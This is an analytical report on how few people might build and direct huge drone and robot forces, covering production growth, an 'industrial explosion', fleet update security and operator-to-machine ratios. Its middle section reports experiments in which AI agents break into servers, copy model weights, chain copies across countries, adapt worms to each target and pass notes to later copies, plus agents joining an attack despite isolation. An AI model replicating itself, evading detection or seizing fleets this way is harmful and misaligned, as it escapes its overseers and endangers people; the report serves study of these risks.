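If output rises in steps every six months, the fastest case produces about 61 million drones over the five years, half of them in the last six months. The plant that makes only weapons produces 600,000. If output doubles once a year, monthly output stays below Ukraine's present rate, so the result depends heavily on the doubling time and the starting point.

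Doubling every six months means quadrupling each year. Only two of the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected grew faster. American tank production grew by a factor of 4.47 a year in the Second World War, and synthetic rubber production by 4.65. The factor was 2.8 for American fighters and 1.91 for Soviet tanks. The example therefore assumes that growth near the fastest on record continues for five years. Manturov's figures for Russia show growth fairly close to this rate over three years.

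### The parts that 10 million drones a month would need

In the example, output reaches 10.24 million drones a month, or about 123 million a year. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. They assume human workers and managers throughout.

At four motors each, the drones would need about 41 million motors a month, or 492 million a year. The next table compares this and other needs with existing supplies. The amounts per drone are assumptions, and the world totals for batteries and cameras are from Denain and Rivière. The other comparisons are rough.

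| Part | Assumed per drone | Needed per year | Existing supply for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 4 | 492 million | About 64 million, if every drone made in 2025 had four |
| Magnets | 40 grams | 4,900 tonnes | Somewhat over 200,000 tonnes of the strong rare-earth type |
| Batteries | 0.1 kilowatt-hours | 12 million kilowatt-hours | 2 billion kilowatt-hours |
| Cameras | 1 | 123 million | 7 billion |
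| Processors for targeting | 1 | 123 million | About 1.2 billion in new smartphones |
| Explosive | 1 kilogram | 123,000 tonnes | About 20,000 tonnes in the 2 million shells a year that the EU set as its target for 2025 |

Batteries and cameras would not limit the build-up, since the drones would use less than 2 percent of the supply of either. Magnets are also plentiful, but China makes about nine-tenths of them. The drones' processors would require a tenth as many chips as the phone industry uses. Motor makers would need to expand their drone business to nearly eight times its present size, which should be possible within a few years because motors are simple. Explosives look hardest to supply, although the EU's shells are only part of world supply. Denain and Rivière expect propellers to run short before most other drone parts, but think production would be easy to scale up.

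At 500 dollars a drone, production at the final year's rate would cost about 61 billion dollars. The Pentagon has asked for 54.6 billion dollars for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, according to Quwa's *Every Drone-Producing Nation Needs China*. A large state could afford the 61 billion dollars, but hardly anyone else could.

World totals are a poor guide to what a buyer can get if the main seller refuses to supply it. American drone makers are not allowed to use Chinese motors or battery packs, and Roblin blames the late deliveries mainly on shortages of permitted motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers, sensors and navigation units. Travis Metz, who runs the American programme, admitted that the great majority of drones the United States bought earlier probably had Chinese motors. He also told Reuters that going from zero to 200,000 is much harder than growing after that.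 A small group starting from nothing would face the same difficulty without the Pentagon's money.

### Robots that build robots

Robots already help build robots, but nobody has publicly shown them doing the whole job. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial arms, has claimed for more than twenty years that its arms assemble other arms in halls that can run for weeks without staff. But Fanuc buys chips and precision gears from other firms, and people still design and service the lines. In 2025, the American company Figure announced a plant to make up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year and said its own humanoids would help build them.

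Companies make far fewer robots than they have announced. RoboFab, the humanoid factory of the American firm Agility Robotics, makes about 150 to 500 robots a year by Denain and Rivière's estimate, at most a twentieth of the company's target of 10,000. The company plans to employ 500 people there. All companies together made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity because they can do little useful work. Industrial robot arms are far more useful in a factory. The world makes about 570,000 of them a year, and their production takes eight years to double.

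The supply of precision gears is the first limit on how many humanoids could be made. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of these gears in its joints, and the present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. Denain and Rivière calculate that to make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about twenty sites as large as Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 workers to build the sites and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. They mostly set aside the possibility that robots would do this work.

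Fixed robot arms can do most tasks in a drone plant, such as mounting motors and soldering wires, if the design stays the same for long enough. Humanoids or other mobile robots matter more for the jobs around the production line, such as unloading lorries, repairing machines and putting up the next building.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought's researchers argue that advanced AI could eventually start an "industrial explosion", in which machines build more machines at an accelerating rate. *The industrial explosion* divides this process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers, and the robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. The third relies on nanotechnology. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the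 physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. The doubling time for this last stage is much more speculative than the others because nobody has built the molecular machines it requires.

Growth could speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly regular percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling of a robot stock takes 12 months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The tenth doubling would take about seven weeks. If this pattern continued, the stock would become infinite after five years (12 months divided by 0.2). Some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then, but the trend doesn't show when.

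Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed of the robot-factory stage from the American input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and thinks such AI could also operate robots. He adds that current systems are not close to it.

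John von Neumann, who described the self-copying machine, also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy could expand. A common way to write the condition is

x = Ax + (d + g)Bx

Here x lists every industry's output, A gives the materials and power used up by each unit of output, and B gives the machines and buildings each unit needs. The share of equipment that wears out each year is d, and g is the growth rate. Robots and computers replace workers and are counted in the tables as equipment. The fastest possible growth rate is the largest g for which the outputs cover everything on the right-hand side.

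The growth rate is easy to calculate when there is only one industry. Suppose a stock of 100 machines makes goods worth 150 machines in a year. Materials and power use up 60, and 20 replace worn-out machines. The remaining 70 are added to the stock, which therefore grows by 70 percent a year and doubles in about 16 months.

Binder calculates a doubling time of roughly one year for the American economy, and well under two years once he includes construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and extra factories would have no workers to staff them. He finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result.

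An economy would take time to reach this pace, because the first robots have to come from factories that still depend on people. In Binder's model of the transition, overall output takes several years to double, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units.

A single industry can grow faster than the rest of the economy by drawing in parts and workers, as Russian drone makers have done. An owner who wants only tens of millions of drones can therefore get them without an industrial explosion. Full automation would mean that the army's supply no longer depends on a workforce. Binder writes that a fully automated economy "would need no defense workers to build the arsenal".

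### Why the growth might be slower

Critics of fast-growth forecasts often argue that mining would limit growth. Ten doublings of an economy would require about a thousand times as much ore, and a new mine can take more than ten years to open. Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive minerals would do little to slow growth. This addresses the cost of minerals better than the delay in getting them, because a late delivery can stop production even if the metal is cheap. Neither problem matters much in the drone example, which would use about 2 percent of the world's strong magnets.

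Energy is a bigger constraint on the whole economy. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. By his own figures, then, yearly doubling is unlikely at the start, when it would matter most to a group racing its rivals.

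Factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière give six to nine months for a fast project in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though refitting a car plant can take only six to ten months. A planner can start new plants before the last ones are ready, but many must then be under construction at once. If a plant takes nine months to build and capacity doubles every six, nearly two plants must be under construction for each one in operation. If a plant takes two years to build, the number rises to fifteen. Cheap, short-lived structures would help, and Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, lists a preference for them among its topics. Drone makers can avoid much of the delay because they can use ordinary workshops.

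Skilled workers know many things that nobody has written down, such as how a good weld looks or why a machine jams on humid days. An AI trained only on manuals would lack this knowledge. Binder points out that developers now train robots on recordings of people operating them remotely, which captures some of it. He also argues that if one task in twenty still required people, output could grow twentyfold before more workers were needed, because those freed from the other tasks could move to that one. This assumes that they can learn it quickly. A ruler would still depend on the people who do the last task, since they could stop production by staying at home and would be hard to replace if nobody else knew how to do it.

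Chip plants combine all these difficulties. They take years to build, rely on unusually skilled staff, and use lithography machines that very few companies can make. Chips can be essential even if, as Binder replies, they are a small share of total cost. A drone builder could stockpile chips more easily than make them. At 5 grams each, the processors for all 61 million drones in the example would weigh about 300 tonnes, or fifteen lorryloads. To prevent stockpiling, export controls would have to take effect before the chips were delivered.

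Governments might also forbid automated industry or slow it down. Binder doubts they could do so for long, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. At his growth rate, a two-year lead means four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in this contest. Binder's argument is strongest for civilian robots, which many people would want. Governments have more reason to restrict plants that make only weapons.

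### Hiding the factories and hitting them

The finished drones would be easy to hide. If each boxed drone takes up 0.03 cubic metres, 61 million of them stacked five metres high would cover about 37 hectares, roughly the floor area of a few very large warehouses. The growth of the industry would be harder to hide, because every motor maker would notice an order for 41 million motors a month, and new plants would show up in satellite images, power use and job advertisements.

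People also leak information. Leaked papers from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, describe a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could add 28,000 bodies a year for Shahed-type attack drones, which fly much further than FPVs. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the plant could raise output by 78 percent by 2029. Outsiders learned of the expansion years before its completion date. A build-up with fewer employees would have fewer people who could leak it.

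A builder could more easily hide what the factories are for. Civil and military drones share most of their parts, and Defense-Aerospace claims, without strong evidence, that Chinese assembly plants can switch to military work within 72 hours. A country that already exports millions of civil drones could start making weapons too without much visible change. A government that arms openly has even less to hide, because foreign observers who count its drones still cannot see who holds the codes that control them. For someone who seeks power through a build-up, hiding who controls the drones may be more useful than hiding the drones themselves.

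Once an enemy has found the factories, long-range drones can reach them. Ukraine has struck the industrial zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from the front, where Russia builds Shaheds, and its drones regularly hit Russian oil plants. DeLong expects fixed sites to become priority targets when both sides have such weapons. The factories' owners will also use mass-produced drones to defend them. Ukraine was making more than 1,500 interceptor drones a day last winter, according to UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026).

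Only severe damage would delay production for long. In the six-month example, destroying half of the plants would set the owner back by one doubling, or six months, and destroying nine-tenths would set the owner back by about 20 months. A strike on the only source of an essential part would do more harm, because the other plants would stop when their stocks ran out.

Ukraine protects its production by spreading it over more than 160 companies, many of them small. That works because each workshop has people who can solder, test and improvise. An owner who replaces them with robots will probably prefer a few large sites, where expensive equipment can run day and night. Large sites are easier to find and bomb. Foreign armies could exploit this weakness, and so could any units at home that still have long-range weapons. Unarmed citizens would have to try cutting off the plants' electricity or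 blocking the roads to them.

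## How AI software copies itself onto other machines

Software is far quicker and cheaper to copy than a factory, but every copy needs an existing computer with electricity and enough storage and processing power. It can get onto that computer only if the owner lets it in or fails to keep it out.

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model normally cannot read its own weights, so it cannot write itself out. But an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools for operating a computer, can copy the file that holds the weights and start a new instance from it. The file serves both purposes of von Neumann's tape, since the agent copies it and the new computer runs it. The agent doesn't have to build a body for the copy, because the copy runs on an existing computer. Copies are exact, so the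 hundredth has the same abilities and weaknesses as the first.

### The worm of 1988

Worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without human help, are much older than AI agents. On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released one onto the internet. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* describes how it entered computers through flaws in common utility programs, reached thousands of machines and disrupted the network for many days. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001), it reached 10 percent of the internet at the time.

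Morris brought computers down by accident. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so it checked whether each computer was already running a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their machines always report a copy, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the same machine would be checked, and copies accumulated until computers stalled. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too congested to deliver them in time.

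The worm could run only on Sun-3 workstations and VAX computers using one family of the Unix operating system, according to *Crisis and aftermath* (Spafford, 1989). It spread so widely because so much of the network used these systems. The same uniformity helped the defenders, who had published several ways to contain the worm by early the next day.

### Testing the steps separately

The UK government's AI Security Institute created RepliBench, the best-known set of tests of whether AI agents could spread on their own. RepliBench divides self-replication into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run and keeping it running. One task requires the agent to buy computing time from a cloud provider, and another requires it to pass a financial service's identity checks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of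 early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on these 11 tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

A 60 percent average on separate tasks can overstate an agent's chance of replicating, because replication requires every step to succeed. If there were four independent steps and the agent had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, since real steps are not independent and an agent can sometimes try again. Results also varied by task. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would also have to avoid detection.

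Scores also depend on the scoring rule. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier RepliBench result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 task groups. That score counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of attempts at a task would pass it about half the time.

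*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives a model one level for making a working copy of itself and another for how well the copying persists and carries over to different computing environments. A copy that runs for a minute in a laboratory would count towards the first level but is no threat to anyone.

In most of these tests, researchers tell the agent to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) instead describes tests in which researchers tell the agent to keep a service running, in one case while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down, and watch whether the agent copies itself. The UK institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. That is reassuring about accidents, but a small group that wanted its software to spread would order it to copy itself.

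### Testing the whole sequence

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to make working copies of themselves. The task did not require the models to break into any system. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research added a break-in to the task. They planted a single weakness on a server and gave an agent one written instruction that named the server as its target. The agent had to take control of the server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions.

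| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

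Opus 4 took over the server in every run but produced a working copy in only two, so a test of the break-in alone would have shown a 100% success rate. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The Claude models could not copy their own weights, which Anthropic does not release, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, and their results measure skill at installing a model.

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and made a working copy in only 7 percent of all runs. Refusals are weak protection, though, because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

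Copies could also make further copies. After a single instruction on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy starting the next attack. The researchers then stopped it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first jump to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, where the targets had different weaknesses.

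At a 6 percent success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to replicate once. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might fit into a day, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intruder. On these numbers the software would multiply, provided that each copy could find enough machines as weak as the test servers, which had no defensive layers and kept login details within easy reach. Air and colleagues did not test that search and think it is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. A real target would also need a data-centre graphics processor and up to 119 gigabytes of free space, which few servers on the internet have.

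The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* make the same objection and say that the most powerful models currently need too much hardware to spread this way. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Their reply is convincing for an AI company but much less so for an army depot.

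AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed replication from the capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, where a high score no longer delays a release.

### Spreading to weaker machines

Only some of the machines an AI worm infects need to run its model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm whose model fitted on a single graphics processor, using a sealed virtual network of servers, workstations and small connected devices. When the worm captured a weaker machine, such as a camera, that machine sent its model requests to a captured machine with a graphics processor.

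Guan and colleagues' worm reached half the network in about five days. Traditional worms spread faster, but administrators can stop one by repairing the single flaw it exploits. This worm worked out a separate attack for each target, so no single repair would have stopped it. It used only known kinds of weakness and did not try to hide. The researchers also left the network undivided, which they call a worst case. They expect that even basic barriers between its parts would have substantially limited the spread.

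In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about 55 dollars each (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). Tokens are short pieces of text, and at that speed a 100-word answer would take more than five minutes.

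Zhou and Freeman also planted a worm on one of eight simulated devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models completed single steps but never the whole sequence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The notes passed on earlier copies' experience without any change to the models' weights.

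Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think replicators built on them would double in number every few days. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' software launched the agents and told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman accept that the missing login makes their results an upper bound. Saxton tried a much smaller model on the cheap computer that controls his home lights, and it reported switching on a garage light that does not exist. Software this unreliable would struggle to complete a long series of steps on a stranger's machine.

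No public evidence shows AI software sustaining itself on other people's computers. To do so, it would have to spread to new machines faster than their owners removed it, and keep this up for months. No test has come close to that. Coordination may be less of an obstacle than survival. According to the evaluation group METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

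### What a weapons fleet would have to allow

None of these experiments involved a weapon. At least four conditions would have to hold for software to spread through a fleet of armed machines and control them.

The onboard computers would need enough processing power to run the copied software. A small drone's targeting processor is closer to a phone than to a data-centre server, and a large language model that needs minutes to produce a sentence could not fly a drone. The intruding software could be much smaller, however. Turchin's three-line program would be enough on a machine that already navigates and recognises people. Alternatively, the reasoning could happen on a captured server, as in Guan and colleagues' worm, but this fails when jamming cuts the radio link.

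The software would also have to suit the hardware. A program for one flight controller may do nothing on another, or crash it.

The software also needs a path to each machine. A boxed drone with its battery disconnected cannot receive anything. Drones usually get their software from a factory computer or a ground station, so an intruder would do better to take over one of those than to attack drones one at a time. Keeping machines off the internet reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached controllers in an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably on memory sticks.

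Finally, the machine has to accept the software as genuine. A manufacturer can sign each update with a secret digital key, so that the drone's computer rejects anything without a valid signature. An intruder then has to steal the key, find a flaw in the check or persuade a keyholder to sign the software.

| Condition | Uniform fleet, updated centrally | Varied fleet, mostly offline |
|---|---|---|
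| Enough onboard computing | Software that runs on one machine runs on all | Some machines cannot run it |
| Compatible hardware | One version is enough | Each type needs its own version |
| Network path | The update server reaches every machine | Somebody has to visit each unit |
| Accepted signature | One key covers the fleet | Several firms hold separate keys |

A simple formula shows why these differences matter so much. Let R be the number of further machines that each captured machine captures in turn:

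R = k × v × p

Here k is the number of other machines an infected machine can reach before somebody cleans it, v is the share of those machines that can run the software, and p is the chance that an attempt on a suitable machine succeeds. The infection grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

Suppose that each captured drone can reach 20 others and succeeds one time in ten. In a uniform fleet v is 1, so R is 2. The number of newly captured drones doubles each round, and at that pace the infection would cover 10,000 drones in about 13 rounds. If the fleet instead has five equally common types and the software runs on only one of them, v falls to 0.2 and R to 0.4. An infection that starts with one drone then reaches fewer than two drones in total, on average, including the first. Isolating the drones also lowers R, to 0.5 if each drone in the uniform fleet can reach only five others.

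AI weakens the protection that comes from using different types of machine. Morris's worm could attack only the systems he had written it for, but an agent that can adapt to four of the five drone types would raise R back to 1.6. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware, although these were consumer devices, not weapons. Isolation holds up better against AI, because an agent cannot reason its way into a machine it has no connection to. But isolation is harder to maintain in a swarm, because the machines have to exchange messages to coordinate.

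Ukraine's fleet happens to be varied because many companies supply it. A government that wants cheap mass production will prefer one design and one update system. This also has a security benefit, because the owner can repair every machine within hours of finding a flaw. But harmful changes can spread just as quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, even though CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than 80 minutes. The computers accepted the update because it came from a trusted source.

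A person who controls such an update system can install new software across the fleet without a worm. Hackers would have to steal the signing key, but a chief engineer or a minister may be able to order its use, and every drone would then accept the new software as genuine. Requiring signed orders and buying from several suppliers make this harder only if no single person controls all the keys.

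## How few people can direct a large robot force

Anyone who controls a fleet's updates can change how its machines behave, but an operation also needs hour-to-hour decisions about where the machines go, what they attack and when they stop. With most attack drones today, a pilot makes these decisions for one machine at a time, so flying ten million at once would take ten million pilots. In Magyar Hírlap's *A háború jövője egyetlen katona kezében lesz* (2025), a representative of Ark Robotics, which supplies robots to more than 20 Ukrainian brigades, argues that drone production can grow much further than the number of pilots. Armies therefore want each person to direct more machines.

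### From steering to setting goals

Software can take over the work of control in steps.

| The person | The machine |
|---|---|
| Steers it all the way | Keeps itself level |
| Marks an area on a map | Plans a route and flies there |
| Picks a target | Flies to the target and attacks it |
| Sets a goal and priorities for a group | Finds targets and shares them out with the others |

Some Ukrainian cargo drones are at the map-marking level. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS, while software keeps them from colliding. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each one by hand only for the final minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month.

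*Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, in The Straits Times, describes Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering. Pasika's attack drones find their own way to an area and circle there until the operator assigns them targets. A swarm given a goal instead of individual targets would need even less guidance. Its commander might order it to stop all vehicles on a road, and the drones would work out among themselves which of them attacks which vehicle.

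### Launching, supervising and approving

A few people can launch many drones if nobody has to guide them afterwards. In September 2024 a light show over Shenzhen flew 10,197 drones from a single computer, but each followed a fixed path and no enemy interfered. The drones that halved Saudi Arabia's oil output in 2019 probably also flew to preprogrammed coordinates, without communicating with one another, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) rejects the common description of Russia's mass Shahed attacks as swarms. A small group could destroy a list of buildings with this level of control, but it would need much more to hold a city whose inhabitants move, hide and surrender.

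Supervisors watch the machines and step in when something goes wrong. Military writers call this being "on the loop", whereas a person "in the loop" approves each attack. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks people will inevitably move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as war speeds up, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?* (2026).

The number of people needed to approve attacks depends on the number of attacks, not the number of machines. If each approval takes 30 seconds, nine people can handle 1,000 attacks an hour, but a million attacks an hour would require more than 8,000 people. A coup might involve few attacks, so a small group of leaders could approve every one. However, 30 seconds is very little time to judge whether a blurred figure is holding a rifle.

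### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of machines that one operator can direct at an acceptable level of performance the fan-out. The usual estimate is

FO = NT / IT + 1

NT is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended, and IT is how long each intervention takes. The 1 stands for the machine the operator is dealing with at that moment. Olsen and Goodrich use an equivalent formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* and stress that intervention time includes time spent thinking.

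Suppose a machine can work alone for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 30 seconds. The fan-out, or the number of machines one operator can handle, is 10 / 0.5 + 1, or 21. Attending to all 21 takes 10.5 minutes, by which time the first one needs attention again. At that ratio, ten million machines would need about 476,000 operators.

| Time unattended | Time per intervention | Machines per operator | Operators for 10 million machines |
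|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 3 | 3.3 million |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 | 1.7 million |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 | 476,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 seconds | 121 | 83,000 |
| 1 day | 30 seconds | 2,881 | 3,500 |

If one person directed all ten million machines and spent 30 seconds on each, every machine would have to operate without direction for about nine and a half years at a time.

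Early experiments found that one person could usefully direct only a small number of robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task, and the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). In a simulated rescue, *Plan or not* (2014) measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct at once, at 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By Olsen and Goodrich's definitions, the planning robot took up 43 percent of the operator's attention and the non-planning robot 60 percent.

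The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one operator can direct. Olsen and Goodrich point out that operators have to remember what each robot is doing, so every intervention takes longer as the group grows. Operators who don't trust a robot also step in sooner, which shortens the time it spends unattended. In a battle, many robots may need help at once. If an ambush stops all 21, the last one waits ten minutes. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggest that operators may do better when they work below their full capacity, so a real force would probably need more operators than the table shows.

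Machines that have to cooperate can be even harder to direct. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) give the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box, where the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. An operator can avoid this by giving one order to the whole group. A 30-second order to 50 machines takes 0.6 seconds of the operator's time per machine, but software then has to decide what each machine does.

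### Layers of AI supervisors

An army of ten million could repeat this arrangement at every level. If each AI supervisor directs 20 units, the lowest layer has 500,000 supervisors, and the layers above it have 25,000, then 1,250, 63, 4 and 1. Six layers are therefore enough, and a person can fill the top post. Human armies have a similar structure, but with a person in every post.

The human bottleneck disappears only if the supervisors' judgement can be trusted. Suppose each layer passes an order on correctly 99 percent of the time. After six steps, about 94 percent of the machines would receive the right order, and about 585,000 would receive a wrong one. The errors would also be clustered, because a mistake by one of the four supervisors just below the commander would misdirect about 2.5 million machines. If all the supervisors run the same AI model, they may all misread a situation in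 the same way, and extra layers would not catch the mistake.

The commander also sees the battle only through summaries of summaries, and he needs people to check them. If the 500,000 supervisors in the lowest layer each make one decision an hour, and human auditors spend 30 seconds on each decision in a 1 percent sample, 42 auditors must be at work at any moment. That is still a small group, but it would check only 5,000 decisions an hour.

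A small version of this hierarchy already exists. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration in California by the start-up Scout AI. A person typed a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. It delegated the work to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones, which gave instructions to the driving and flight software. One of the drones blew up an empty truck with no further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports such experiments but warns that the models' reliability and security are hard to verify. The target was one known truck on a test site, so the demonstration is little evidence of how the supervising models would judge a crowd.

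### Ratios in trials and in combat

The highest ratios come from trials without a real enemy.

| When and where | People | Machines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research flights, published in 2016 | 2 | 50 aircraft | No opponent |
| Fort Campbell, November 2021 | 1 | 174 (84 in the air, 90 on the ground) | Mock urban battle |
| Ukraine, September 2025 | 1 | 3 (a scout and two bombers) | Combat |
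| American test range, early 2026 | 1 | 3 | Live warheads |
| Ukraine, August 2026 | 1 | 5 bombers | Combat unit short of pilots |

The Fort Campbell trial concluded OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two teams built swarms for it. In the system that Taranta and colleagues describe, the operator chose a tactic for a group, and the software broke it into simple actions for each robot. Julie Adams, a computer scientist, worked with the other team. Her research found that one person can supervise more than 100 robots, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. In The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, she calls the work a first step. She told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research a person's workload rose with the number of ground robots, and performance often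 fell. Drones meet fewer obstacles, such as kerbs, than ground robots do.

The Chinese state-owned company CETC flew 119 fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it released a video of a lorry with 48 launch tubes. Neither demonstration showed how many machines one person could direct against an enemy who was jamming the radio links.

In an American test with live warheads, one soldier supervised three small drones as they attacked separate targets. CHIP's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) calls it probably the first documented lethal attack in which one person controlled several drones. The soldier gave general orders, and Auterion's Nemyx software, which ran on each drone, divided the work among them.

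Ukraine uses drone swarms in combat, but they are small. Swarmer, the company behind the scout and its two bombers, has tested up to 25 drones together. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, says it first used early swarm technology in combat in April 2024. He says in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* that the technology is not ready to decide what counts as a valid target. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian bomber unit Lasar's Group is putting one operator in charge of a whole raid to save manpower.

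The enemy and the warheads each explain part of the gap between 174 machines and five. A mistake near the front can kill people on the operator's own side, while one in a mock battle only loses a robot. The operator of a combat system also makes more of the decisions, either choosing the target or flying the final approach.

Newer programmes are more ambitious. Sweden wants one soldier to direct up to 100 drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that turns spoken commands into instructions for swarms in the air and at sea. Later phases include attacking targets. Several defence officials want generative AI to translate the commands but not to control the drones, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026),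 from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a November Pentagon statement about what is probably the same contest, whose results had not yet been announced. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should be operational by October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026).

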